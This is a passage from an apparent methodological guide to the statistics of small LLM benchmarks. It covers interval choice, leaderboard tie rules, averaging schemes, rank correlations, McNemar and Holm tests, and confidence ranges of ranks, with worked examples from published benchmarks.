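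None of the simple formulas works when items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. In simulations with grouped items, only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate reached the right coverage at all sample sizes. Clustered standard errors, the usual correction for grouped data, fell short of the right coverage in small samples. The 576 healthcare answers in DEEPWEB-BENCH are grouped, so we can't use n = 576 in Wilson's formula.

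### Are the priors arbitrary?

Critics of Bayesian intervals object that the result depends on a prior that somebody had to choose. Bowyer and colleagues reply that they use a uniform prior precisely so that the benchmark results, and not anyone's expectations about a model, determine the error bars. They accept that an informative prior could give narrower intervals, but say that the knowledge needed to set one is usually unavailable or unreliable. (Scores from a benchmark's other domains are one possible source, which a later section covers.)

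They also tested the uniform prior when it is wrong. Their main simulation favoured it because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution, which guarantees that the Bayesian interval's coverage averages 95%. They therefore kept the uniform prior but drew the true rates from three narrower distributions, one centred on 50% and two on high or low rates. The Bayesian intervals became too wide in small samples, but this excess width shrank quickly as the number of items grew. The Bayesian intervals' coverage generally stayed at or above that of the CLT intervals.

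That defence is reasonable for systems of middling ability but weaker for very hard benchmarks. A uniform prior gives a 95% probability to true rates above 5%, but in SWE-sweep every configuration resolves less than 5% of the bugs overall. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, at 0.1%, would almost always score 0 of 4 on a four-bug repository. The uniform-prior interval for 0 of 4 starts at 0.5%, so it would miss the true rate. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals start at 0% after a score of zero, so they would include it.

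### The case for frequentist defaults

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a Python package that automatically chooses statistical methods for small AI evaluations. Where possible, Arawjo prefers frequentist methods, such as Wilson and Clopper–Pearson, which use no prior. To choose the defaults, he simulated right-or-wrong items at 12 true rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 samples for each combination of rate and sample size. The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals from these simulations. It includes the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian method whose prior puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% than a uniform prior does.

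| Interval | Coverage, 15 items | Coverage, 50 items | Worst case | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 87.5% | 16.6% | 18.2 points |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 87.8% | 16.6% | 18.3 points |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.2% | 90.8% | 20.9 points |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 94.7% | 89.0% | 20.2 points |
| Clopper–Pearson | 98.6% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 23.0 points |

Worst-case coverage is the lowest coverage at any combination of true rate and sample size. Wald intervals are on average only about three points narrower than Wilson intervals, but they miss the true rate far more often.

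Arawjo also ranked the methods by an interval score, which is each interval's width plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which it misses the true rate. Jeffreys scored slightly better than Wilson on the simulated data (0.239 against 0.244, where lower is better), but slightly worse on small samples from real benchmarks, where he treated the full benchmark's score as the true rate. He made Wilson the default because he wanted a frequentist method "for consistency".

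His broader reasons for avoiding Bayesian methods are mostly practical. Users may find priors hard to set, many Bayesian methods need heavier computation, and some of his audience expects frequentist results. The computing objection matters little for a single cell, since the uniform-prior interval has a simple formula. He also doesn't avoid Bayesian methods entirely. When two systems have ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5, evalstats uses a Bayesian interval for the difference between them.

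For a single right-or-wrong cell, he and Bowyer's team both reject the Wald interval and the bootstrap for small samples, recommend Wilson, and find Clopper–Pearson wider than necessary. According to *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021), an influential 2001 review by Brown and colleagues had already recommended Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples.

They differ more on how small a sample can be. Bowyer and colleagues tested benchmarks with only three items, whereas evalstats reports no statistics below 15. Arawjo says he needed a cutoff to focus the analysis, so this minimum isn't evidence that Wilson intervals stop working at 14 items. It also applies to the human labels that the package uses to correct scores from AI graders. Many domain cells in published benchmarks have too few items to get an interval from his package.

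### Which interval to use

For right-or-wrong items, the Wilson interval is the best default at any cell size. It needs no prior, stays between 0% and 100%, and never has zero width. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses it for these reasons, with small sets of tasks and many rates near zero.

When a safety claim will depend on the limit, Clopper–Pearson is the better choice, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n) if the claim rests on a score of zero. The extra width is justified there because Wilson's interval can be too narrow. A system with a true rate of 70% fails two items out of two 9% of the time, but Wilson's interval for 0 of 2 ends at 66%, which excludes the true rate.

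A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior suits readers who want a probability statement about the true rate, unless rates near 0% or 100% are expected. If items are grouped, the interval needs to come from a model that includes the groups. Wilson's formula doesn't apply when graders give partial credit on a fixed scale. For those scores, Arawjo recommends computing a t-interval on logit-transformed scores, which keeps the limits within the scale.

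Whoever produces the table should pick the interval method before seeing the scores and use it for every cell. Otherwise they could raise the upper limit for a score of 0 out of 2 from 66% to 84% by switching from Wilson to Clopper–Pearson.

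## How the rule for ties changes the leaderboard

A leaderboard ranks systems, so its builder needs a rule for tied scores. The rule hardly matters when each domain has hundreds of items, but with only two, most systems tie with several others in every domain, and the rule can determine which one comes first.

### Four ways to rank tied systems

Suppose four systems score 100%, 50%, 50% and 0% in a domain. *Shared best ranking* gives both tied systems the better of the two places they occupy and skips the next, so the ranks are 1, 2, 2, 4. *Dense ranking* skips nothing, so the ranks are 1, 2, 2, 3. *Average ranking* gives each tied system the mean of the two places, so the ranks are 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4. A *forced order* ranks the systems 1, 2, 3, 4 and separates tied systems by row, name or submission date. Sorting a spreadsheet produces a forced order even if nobody chose that rule.

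The differences between tie rules matter when someone averages ranks across domains. Suppose five systems, A to E, are tested on three domains of two items each. B scores 100%, 100% and 0%, and the other four score 50% in every domain. B has the most correct answers, 4 of 6, while each of the others has 3.

| Rule | B's average rank | Others' average rank | B's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared best | 2.33 | 1.67 | Last |
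| Dense | 1.33 | 1.67 | First |
| Average | 2.33 | 3.17 | First |
| Forced, by name | 2.33 | A 1.67, C 2.67, D 3.67, E 4.67 | Second |

When tied systems share the best rank, B comes last overall because its lead after a win is smaller than its deficit after a loss. In each of the first two domains, B ranks 1 and the other four systems rank 2, so B is one place ahead. In the third, the other four share rank 1 and B ranks 5, four places behind. With average ranks, B is 2.5 places ahead after each win (1 against 3.5) and 2.5 places behind after its loss (5 against 2.5), so its two wins outweigh the loss.

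If B had answered one more question correctly in the third domain, all five systems would have tied there, and B would have moved from last place to first under the shared best rule. Its mean rank would have been 1.00, against 1.67 for each of the other systems. B would also have been first with average ranks, at 1.67 against 3.33.

B's place under that rule also depends on how many systems tie with one another. B is first against A alone, with an average of 1.33 to A's 1.67. If C joins, all three average 1.67. If D joins as well, B drops to last, although no system's answers have changed. A company that entered several nearly identical versions of its model could push a rival down in this way.

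Dense ranking has a different drawback. In a two-item domain, the worst possible dense rank is 3, however many systems compete, but in a domain with 50 items and ten systems it can be 10. Differences between systems in the larger domain therefore tend to dominate the average, even if the builder didn't intend that.

The forced order is the hardest rule to defend. A and E have identical scores in every domain, yet A comes first and E last because of their names. Adding more domains doesn't remove this advantage, because A benefits from every tie. Breaking each tie at random would at least be fair, and averaged over many draws it would give the same result as average ranking.

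Average ranking is the best of the four rules for combining domains because the ranks in each domain add up to the same total however many systems tie. It can't make B's lead more certain, though, because B is ahead by only one correct answer out of six.

### Ties in win rates

Some leaderboards use win rates instead of ranks. A system's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other systems that it wins, averaged over domains. In the example, each system has 12 comparisons, four in each domain. B wins eight, loses four and never ties, so its win rate is 67% under any rule for ties. Each of the others loses to B twice, beats it once and ties nine times.

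| A tie counts as | B | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| A win | 67% | 83% |
| Half a win | 67% | 46% |
| A loss | 67% | 8% |

The rules for counting ties in a win rate match the rules for ranking tied systems. With M systems, a system's win rate is (M − its average rank) / (M − 1). Counting ties as wins is equivalent to giving tied systems the best place they occupy, counting them as half-wins to giving them the average of those places, and counting them as losses to giving them the worst (1, 3, 3, 4). Counting ties as losses favours systems with uneven results.

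### How real leaderboards treat ties

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is an open-source framework for testing models, with public leaderboards. It entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate, but published descriptions of that measure disagree about ties. *InstructEval* (2023) describes it as the fraction of comparisons in which a model "performs better", which, taken literally, gives no credit for a tie. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues use a formula that counts every comparison in which a model's score is at least as high, so a tie is a win. In the five-system example, B ranks first if ties earn no credit and last if they count as wins.

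*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes HELM's measure as a Borda count, a voting method that gives a candidate zero points for last place, one for second-to-last, and so on. Gordienko and colleagues note that Borda counts and mean win rates produce the same order when there are no ties. With ties, whether the orders match depends on how each method splits the points. Anyone who wants to reproduce an old HELM ranking with tied scores should check the code that produced it.

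HELM used win rates because its tests had different metrics, and averaging scores on different scales makes little sense. According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM Capabilities switched to mean scores in 2025 because win rates depend on which models are in the table and can change a lot after small changes in scores. Both problems are worse in small cells, where one answer can move a system past a group of tied systems.

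Gordienko and colleagues also argue for win rates because they are harder to game. They calculated how many subjects a developer would have to train a model on, raising its score on each to 100%, to reach the top of a leaderboard. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, the median model needed 16 subjects if the leaderboard used mean scores and 44.5 if it used mean win rates. That resistance to gaming is an advantage where cheating is the main worry, but it doesn't help with chance, the main problem in a two-item domain.

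More recent HELM leaderboards, such as Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), report mean scores. So does HELM Long Context, which tests models on very long inputs and publishes enough detail to try other rules. It has five tasks with 100 items each, and its table of 11 models still contains seven tied pairs within tasks. Recalculating the order gives the same result whether tied models share the best rank or the average of their ranks, so the tie rule makes no difference at this size.

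Ordering models by average rank instead of mean score does change the leaderboard. GPT-4.1 mini falls from second to fifth, and Llama 4 Maverick rises from fifth to second. Their mean scores are close, at 0.530 and 0.519. GPT-4.1 mini's lead comes largely from one question-answering task, where it scores 0.64 and Maverick scores 0.55, and average ranks don't reflect the size of such gaps.

Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. It now gives each model a unique rank based on its score. Next to the rank, it shows a "rank spread", the range of places the model could hold given all the models' confidence intervals. An Arena help page updated in March 2026 lists both columns.

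Arena's older tables had shared ranks. In a snapshot from autumn 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* ranked the top ten text models 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, although several models with the same rank had different scores. The sequence fits none of the four rules above, but it fits the formula Arena now uses for the best rank in a model's spread, which is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above that model's.

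That formula can rank a model higher because it has less data. Fewer votes mean a wider interval, which is more likely to overlap with the leader's. GPT-4.5, with a score of 1441 from 14,644 votes, shared first place, while ChatGPT-4o, one point lower with 40,052 votes, was in the group ranked second. Printing a unique rank next to a spread avoids this problem if readers look at both.

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, counts ties as half-wins. If a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, it gets the score of a simple baseline method, so two models that fail the same task tie with each other and with the baseline. Exact ties should otherwise be rare, because forecast errors can take almost any value.

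A leaderboard can also break ties with a second measure. BountyBench, a security benchmark from Stanford CRFM, tests five AI agents on 40 software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Three agents tie for best at finding the flaws without hints, with two flaws each (5.0%). The table also gives the total rewards for the flaws each of them found, which were $2,400, $1,350 and $1,025. These totals are more informative than alphabetical order, but individual rewards range from $10 to $30,485, so a single lucky find could decide the ranking.

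### Averaging over domains or over items

Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids the tie rule but requires choosing between two kinds of average. A *macro-average* is the mean of the domain scores, so each domain counts equally. A *micro-average* is the share of all items answered correctly, so domains with more items count more. The two averages are the same when all domains have the same number of items, as in the five-system example, where both give B 67% and the others 50%. When domain sizes differ, they can rank two systems in opposite orders.

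| Domain | Items | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 90 | 63 correct (70%) | 54 correct (60%) |
| Chemistry | 8 | 4 correct (50%) | 4 correct (50%) |
| Music | 2 | 0 correct (0%) | 2 correct (100%) |
| Micro-average | 100 | 67% | 60% |
| Macro-average | | 40% | 70% |

P answers seven more questions correctly overall, but Q leads by 30 points on the macro-average because of two music questions. If each system had answered one of those two correctly, P would lead on the macro-average too, by 56.7% to 53.3%.

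With D domains, one item in a domain of n items is worth 100 / (D × n) points of the macro-average. A music question is therefore worth 16.7 points and a law question 0.37, a ratio of 45 to 1. These unequal weights also make the macro-average noisier than the micro-average. If a system's true rate is 50% in every domain, the standard deviation is 13.3 points for the macro-average and 5.0 points for the micro-average. The two music questions account for 79% of the macro-average's variance.

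The SWE-bench Verified counts from earlier show the same effect in real data. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 251 of 500 tasks, a micro-average of 50.2%. The macro-average over the 12 repositories is higher, at 62.0%, because flask and seaborn both have rates of 100% but only three tasks between them. If Yu and colleagues had not strengthened the tests for the single flask task, the micro-average would have been 0.2 points lower and the macro-average 8.3 points lower.

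A micro-average suits a benchmark whose mix of items matches real use, while a macro-average suits readers who care equally about every subject. But weighting domains equally only makes sense if each domain has enough items to support its share of the total. HELM Arabic reduces the imbalance by using at most 1,000 randomly chosen items from each subset, which shrinks the large subsets but can't add items to the small ones.

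### Leads that rest on a few datasets

An average can also hide how much of a lead comes from one or two domains. In *Position*, a paper on "state-of-the-art" claims, Oh (2026) tested this on ten public leaderboards for language, speech, images, video, tables and forecasting. For every pair of models in the top 20 on each leaderboard (14 on the two forecasting leaderboards), Oh found the smallest share of datasets whose removal would erase or reverse the lead of the model with the better mean.

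Removing at most 20% of the datasets was enough for 32% to 75% of pairs, depending on the leaderboard, and for 35% on HELM's MMLU leaderboard. Two leaderboards have only eight datasets, so the 20% limit allows removing just one. That was enough for 32% of pairs on the speech recognition leaderboard and 52% on the tabular classification leaderboard.

This test is demanding because it removes the datasets that favour the leader most. Dropping datasets at random would reverse fewer leads. Still, a reader told that one model is better than another would probably want to know that the claim depends on one dataset out of eight.

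Oh also checked whether the leader wins on more than 60% of datasets and whether its average lead exceeds 0.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between datasets. Across the ten leaderboards, 39% to 75% of pairs failed at least one of the three checks.

The thresholds don't work well for benchmarks with few domains. In the five-system example, B passes all three checks against each rival. It wins two of three domains (67%), and its average lead is 0.29 standard deviations. Removing either of the domains it won would erase its lead, but B still passes because one domain is 33% of the benchmark, above the 20% threshold. No lead can fail that check on a benchmark with fewer than five domains. For small benchmarks, reporting the number of domains that would have to be removed to erase the lead is better than reporting the percentage.

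A better system can fail the 60% check when ties are common, because Oh counts only outright wins. The two systems described earlier, with true rates of 50% and 30%, tie in 36% of two-item domains. The better one wins outright in only 47%, so it would usually fail the check in a benchmark with many such domains. If ties count as half-wins, its expected rate is 65%, which passes. The rule for ties matters less on Oh's own leaderboards, because most of them use finely graded error measures.

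More datasets help establish which model has the better average, even if its lead remains uneven. Oh's significance tests separate 75% of model pairs on MMLU, which has 57 subjects, but less than 10% on each of the two leaderboards with eight datasets. Oh doubts that more datasets would help, because the failure rates on MMLU stayed about the same whether the analysis used 7 subjects or all 57. But none of the three checks becomes easier to pass just because there are more datasets, so that result is weak evidence about how well we can identify the better model.

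### Ties in rank correlations

Builders often defend a leaderboard by showing that its order agrees with another one, such as the order from a second set of items. A common measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of systems and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (concordant) and those they put in opposite orders (discordant). A pair that ties in either ranking is neither. Two versions of tau differ in what they divide by:

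tau-a = (concordant − discordant) / all pairs

tau-b = (concordant − discordant) / √(pairs untied in ranking 1 × pairs untied in ranking 2)

Kendall's tau-a and tau-b both range from −1 to 1 when there are no ties. Ties keep tau-a from reaching either end of that range, as *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) explains in a review of such measures for medicine. Tau-b corrects for this and is the version the statistics program R computes.

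The five-system example has ten pairs, six of which tie in every domain. The scores in the first two domains are identical, so the four remaining pairs are all concordant. Tau-a is 4/10 = 0.4, which looks like weak agreement even though the rankings are identical. Tau-b is 4/√(4 × 4) = 1. Between the first and third domains, the same four pairs are discordant, so tau-a is −0.4 and tau-b is −1.

Tau-b is the better default, but in small cells it can make a result look far more conclusive than the data justify. All four untied pairs involve B, so B alone accounts for the swing from 1 to −1. If every system ties in one of the rankings, tau-b is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

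Forcing an order before computing tau is worse than either version. If the builder breaks ties by name in the first and third domains, the six tied pairs all become concordant, and tau rises to (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. The two domains give opposite orders for every pair that is tied in neither, yet tau is positive because both lists break ties alphabetically.

Ties cause similar problems in tests of automatic measures of translation quality. *Ties Matter* (2023) gives an example with 15 pairs in which one measure gets 1 pair wrong and another gets 6 wrong, counting ties. The existing versions of tau score the first measure about the same as the second or lower, because they give no credit for correctly predicting a tie. Rounding one measure's scores into broad bands, which creates more ties, could also greatly raise its correlation, partly because the correlation became undefined for some groups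 of translations and they dropped out of the average. A builder who reports tau for small domains should therefore name the version and give the numbers of concordant, discordant and tied pairs.

Two rankings can be highly correlated and still differ at the top, even when there are few ties. *Position* (2026), a different paper from Oh's, ranked 54 models on HELM Lite by their mean score over ten tests and then by their worst score on any test. The Spearman correlation (the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks) was 0.89, but one model moved 21 places and the two top fives had no model in common.

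## Testing differences and giving each system a range of ranks

All the tie rules in the previous section rank the higher-scoring system first, even when it leads by a single answer. A significance test estimates how often two equally good systems would produce a lead at least that large. Testing every pair of systems makes it possible to replace each system's rank with the range of ranks it could hold given the data.

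### Why only disagreements count

When systems A and B both get an item right, or both get it wrong, the item doesn't show which is better. The comparison depends entirely on the discordant items, which one system gets right and the other gets wrong. If A and B are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being the one that gets a given discordant item right.

The exact McNemar test, also called the sign test, uses this fact. If b discordant items favour A and c favour B, the two-sided p-value is

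p = 2 × P(min(b, c) or fewer heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This is the probability that equally good systems would split their discordant items at least this unevenly. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05. When all b items favour the same system, p = 2 × (1/2)ᵇ = 2¹⁻ᵇ.

| Discordant items, all one way | p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
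| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |

In a two-item cell, the p-value is at least 0.5, even if A scores 100% and B scores 0%. If two equally good systems disagreed on both items, one system would win both half the time. A significant result takes at least six discordant items, and more if each system wins some of them. A split of eight to one is significant (p = 0.039), but seven to one isn't (p = 0.070).

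The test can also show that a whole benchmark is too small. In ClinEdge, the medical benchmark with 32 cases, the best of the seven systems passed eight cases and the worst passed five. If the best system passed all five of the cases the worst one passed, the two differ on three cases and p is 0.25. Any other overlap gives a higher p-value. The test therefore can't separate any two of the seven systems on the full set of 32 cases, let alone on a specialty with one case.

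In Python, the SciPy call binomtest(b, b + c, 0.5) returns this p-value. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this test to compare a Yiddish language model with a Llama model on reducing words to their dictionary forms, and counts every word as a separate item. If a model tends to get several words wrong when it misreads a sentence, the p-values will be too small, for the same reason that the 64 answers in one DEEPWEB-BENCH task don't count as 64 items.

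Some statisticians consider the exact test too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs of results and no true difference. The rate averaged 2.0%, although the test permits 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. If all b discordant items favour one system, this halves the p-value to (1/2)ᵇ, so five such items are enough for significance at the 5% level.

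The mid-p test's false positive rate never exceeded 5% in any of those scenarios, but it isn't guaranteed to stay below that. When two equally good systems disagree on exactly five items, all five favour the same system 6.25% of the time, and mid-p counts that result as significant at the 5% level. Mid-p is reasonable for cells of ten or more items, and the exact test is safer when a claim needs a guaranteed error rate. In a two-item cell the choice doesn't matter, because even mid-p can't go below 0.25.

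Whoever runs the comparison should choose between the exact test and the usual large-sample version before seeing the results, because their p-values can fall on opposite sides of 0.05. In an example from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), two models differed by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a benchmark with 10,042 questions. The large-sample version gave p = 0.049, and the exact test gave p = 0.054.

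### How a t-test makes two items look conclusive

A paired t-test divides the average difference between two systems by its standard error, which it estimates from how much the differences vary between items. If a domain has two items and A gets both right while B gets both wrong, both differences are 1, so the estimated standard error is zero, the t-statistic is infinite and the p-value is 0. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.5 for the same data. The Wald interval also fails at a score of 0% because its estimated standard error is zero.

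The statistics program R does not run a t-test on data with essentially no variance and prints the error "data are essentially constant". When a user asked how to make R ignore the error, Pikal (2008, *How to make t.test handle "NA" and "essentially constant values"?*) replied that the user should be grateful for it. SciPy's developers debated what their t-test function should return for such data, and Smith (2012, *Resolving PR 235*) pointed out that zero variance clearly violates the test's assumptions.

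Graded scores can cause nearly the same problem without an error message to alert the user. If A beats B by 30 points on one item and 31 on the other, t is 61 and p is 0.01, because the two differences happen to be close. That p-value is correct only if the differences follow a normal distribution, and two items are too few to check that.

### How many items a comparison needs

The number of items needed depends on how often the systems disagree as well as on the gap between them. Let δ be the difference between their true rates and d the share of items on which they disagree. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, a standard approximation is

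n ≈ 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

The two systems from earlier have true rates of 50% and 30%. If the better one solves everything the weaker one solves, d is 20% and n is about 31. If their results are independent, d is 50% and n is about 90. These values of n are slightly too low for small samples. In the first case, the exact test needs 39 items rather than 31.

Kotawala applied the formula to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 12,032 questions. The models ranked second and third differed by 1.73 points, and the fifth and sixth by 1.88 points. Separating second from third takes only 778 questions, because those two models got mostly the same questions right, while separating fifth from sixth takes 5,786. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs need more than 12,032 questions to separate.

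A comparison of two models should use their paired results on each item rather than two separate scores with their own intervals. On 40 model comparisons from an older leaderboard, a formula that ignored the pairing required a median of 2.15 times as many items as one that used it.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Ten systems form 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and each pair's test has a 5% false-positive rate, an average of 2.25 pairs will wrongly appear significantly different.

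Holm's correction limits the chance of making even one false claim to a chosen error rate, α. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit and treats that comparison and all later ones as not significant.

Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200, and α is 0.05. The Holm correction compares them in that order with limits of 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two pass, the third fails, and the procedure stops. The simpler Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with α/4 = 0.0125, so only the smallest would pass. Both corrections are valid however the tests depend on one another, which matters here because all the systems answer the same items.

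*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) uses exact McNemar tests on cells of about 20 items. It applies Holm's correction twice, once over all 40 tests and once over the 28 planned in writing beforehand. With 40 tests, no result is significant unless the smallest p-value is at most 0.00125. That takes at least 11 discordant items, all in the same direction, so a cell with ten items could never supply the first significant result.

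### Building a range of ranks

Pairwise tests produce a long list of claims, such as "A is better than D". Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, turn that list into a range of ranks for each system. With M systems, rank 1 as the best and a confidence level of 95%, the steps for one system are:

1. Test whether each of the other M − 1 systems is better than this one, using one-sided p-values. With exact tests and b discordant items all one way, the one-sided p-value is (1/2)ᵇ.
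2. Apply Holm's correction to those M − 1 p-values with α = 2.5%, and count the systems that pass. The best possible rank is 1 plus this count.
3. Test whether each of the other systems is worse, apply Holm's correction again at 2.5%, and count. The worst possible rank is M minus this count.

A system's range of ranks excludes the places taken by systems that the tests show to be better or worse than it. If the tests show that two of ten systems are better than a given system and three are worse, that system's rank is between 3 and 7.

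If five systems are tested on 20 items and each solves everything that the lower-scoring ones solve, the number of discordant items for each pair is the difference between their two scores.

| System | Correct | Shown to be better | Shown to be worse | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | none | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| B | 16 | none | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| C | 12 | none | E | 1 to 4 |
| D | 9 | A, B | none | 3 to 5 |
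| E | 4 | A, B, C | none | 4 to 5 |

The p-values for A and B being better than D are (1/2)⁹ = 0.0020 and (1/2)⁷ = 0.0078. These are below Holm's first two limits, 0.025/4 = 0.0063 and 0.025/3 = 0.0083, respectively. C leads D by three items, and its p-value of 0.125 is too high to pass. D leads E by five items, but the p-value for E being worse, 0.031, is above the first limit for the systems that might be worse. D's rank is therefore between 3 and 5.

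C scores 60% against A's 90%, yet it could still be the best of the five systems. With the same scores, the ranges would have been at least as wide if the weaker systems had solved some items that the stronger ones missed.

With ten systems, Holm's first limit is 0.025/9 = 0.0028. Eight discordant items that all favor the same system give a p-value of 0.0039, which is above the limit, and nine give 0.0020, which is below it. No range can narrow unless some pair of systems has at least nine discordant items, so a cell with eight items or fewer gives every system a range of 1 to 10, whatever the scores. Such a range means that the cell has too few items to rank the systems, not that they are equally good.

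Neuhof and Benjamini use paired t-tests in their analyses, which is reasonable when each value is an average over many observations or when there are hundreds of values. The steps work with any valid p-values, so a benchmark builder with few items per domain should use exact tests instead. With t-tests, a system that got both of two items right could appear to beat every system that got both wrong.

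### One system or all of them

Each range above has at least a 95% chance of containing that system's true rank, but with ten systems, the chance that at least one range is wrong could be as high as 50%. Simultaneous ranges have a 95% chance of all being right. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), also by Neuhof and Benjamini, computes them by applying Holm's correction once, at 5%, to all M(M − 1) one-sided p-values.

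The table shows how many discordant items, all one way, some pair needs before any bound can move.

| Systems | Per-system ranges | Simultaneous ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 11 |
| 20 | 10 | 13 |
| 50 | 11 | 16 |

The numbers grow slowly because each extra discordant item halves the p-value. Adding systems to a leaderboard is therefore a small problem compared with having too few items.

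Per-system ranges suit a reader who asks about one system chosen before seeing the results. A reader who picks the leader from the table needs simultaneous ranges, because luck partly explains why that system came first. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018) make this point about hospital rankings in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*. They also note that the candidates for first place are all the systems whose simultaneous range includes rank 1.

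Neuhof and Benjamini compared their per-system ranges with Arena's "rank spread", using votes on 45 models. About half of their ranges were identical to Arena's, and most of the others were wider. Gemma 3 27B, for example, had a range of 14–24 under Arena's method and 11–24 under theirs. Arena's rule requires intervals that don't overlap. For two independent and equally precise scores, this takes a gap of about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

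### Why bootstrapping fails near ties

A more common way to get a range of ranks is to bootstrap the items, rank the systems on each resample and take the middle 95% of each system's ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini tested this method on simulated scores for 10 or 30 systems, with 10 or 200 normally distributed values per system. They measured how often the ranges contained the true ranks, at confidence levels from 90% to 98%.

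| Method | Coverage with true ties | Coverage without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 66.1% | 98.4% |
| Pairwise tests with Holm | 98.4% | 99.9% |

With 30 systems, some of them tied, the bootstrap's 95% ranges had a coverage of about 57%, and increasing the data from 10 values per system to 200 didn't improve it.

Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, explain why. Suppose systems A and B are equally good, but A happens to lead by six points. The bootstrap treats this lead as real and adds noise around it, so the gaps in the resamples centre on six points instead of zero, and A comes first in most of them. With more items, the accidental lead shrinks, but the spread of the resamples shrinks at the same rate, so A still leads in most of them.

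The error in bootstrap rank ranges grows when many systems are tied. If ten systems are equally good, the correct range for each is 1 to 10. A system that came first by luck will seldom come last in the resamples, so its bootstrap range will tend to leave out the worst ranks.

Near ties cause the same trouble, and they are more common in small cells. Hall and Miller treat two systems as nearly tied if the gap between them is about as large as the sampling noise, which is proportional to 1/√n. They recommend drawing resamples smaller than the original data, so that the resampling noise is larger than any accidental lead. But each resample must contain many items and still be a small fraction of the data, which isn't possible with a ten-item cell.

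Methods with reliable coverage usually give wider ranges. In one of the simulations without ties (ten systems, ten values each, moderate noise), ranges from pairwise tests spanned 42% of the available places on average, compared with 23% for the bootstrap.

Exact methods can also give narrower ranges. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) ranks Australian political parties using survey answers. In Greater Melbourne, the paper's exact method gave the Green Party a single possible rank, 4, while the bootstrap gave a range of 3 to 7. In the seven least populous territories, the samples were too small to give informative ranges.

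The R package *csranks* (2024) computes both per-system and simultaneous ranges of ranks, but Neuhof and Benjamini warn that it assumes normality and isn't suited to small samples.

### What 100 questions per subject can separate

In their July 2026 paper, Neuhof and Benjamini applied rank ranges to MMLU, the multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. They used 15 models and sampled 100 questions from each subject. Each model had answered every question under 100 wordings of the prompt, and they averaged its results over the wordings.

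In clinical knowledge, the ranges separated several groups of models, but in virology the 15 models were almost indistinguishable. Results like virology's were common. In 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three, so those subjects gave almost no information about the order of the models, even with 100 questions each. A leaderboard that ran each question only once would have noisier scores than these averages and would probably separate even fewer models.

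The results also depend on the unit used in the test. Treating every combination of subject, question and wording as a separate unit gives 570,000 units and a single rank for each model. But those units aren't independent, and the result applies only to that set of questions and prompts. Using the 57 subjects as units supports claims about new subjects, but the ranges then overlap and three models could be fourth. Within a subject, scores varied more between questions than between wordings, so ranges calculated with wordings as the units are too narrow for a claim about new questions.

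Neuhof and Benjamini suggest filtering out the uninformative subjects before ranking models on the whole benchmark. Choosing subjects and ranking models on the same data would invalidate the guarantee, so they split the 5% error allowance into 1.5% for the filtering and 3.5% for the final ranges. The filtered ranking is easier to interpret, but it covers only 30 of the 57 subjects and leaves out virology, for example.

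Their June paper also combines the subject ranges to predict a system's rank in a new subject. The predicted range runs from a value near the good end of the system's best possible ranks across all the subjects to a value near the bad end of its worst possible ranks. On MMLU, they used 47 subjects to predict the other ten, with a guaranteed coverage of only 45%.

Having few domains limits how high that guarantee can be. With 12 domains and 95% ranges, the paper's formula allows a guarantee of at most about 80%. Above that, the predicted range covers every rank from first to last. If each domain has only two items, the predicted range covers every rank even with a lower guarantee, because no domain's range excludes any rank.

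### Differences too small to matter

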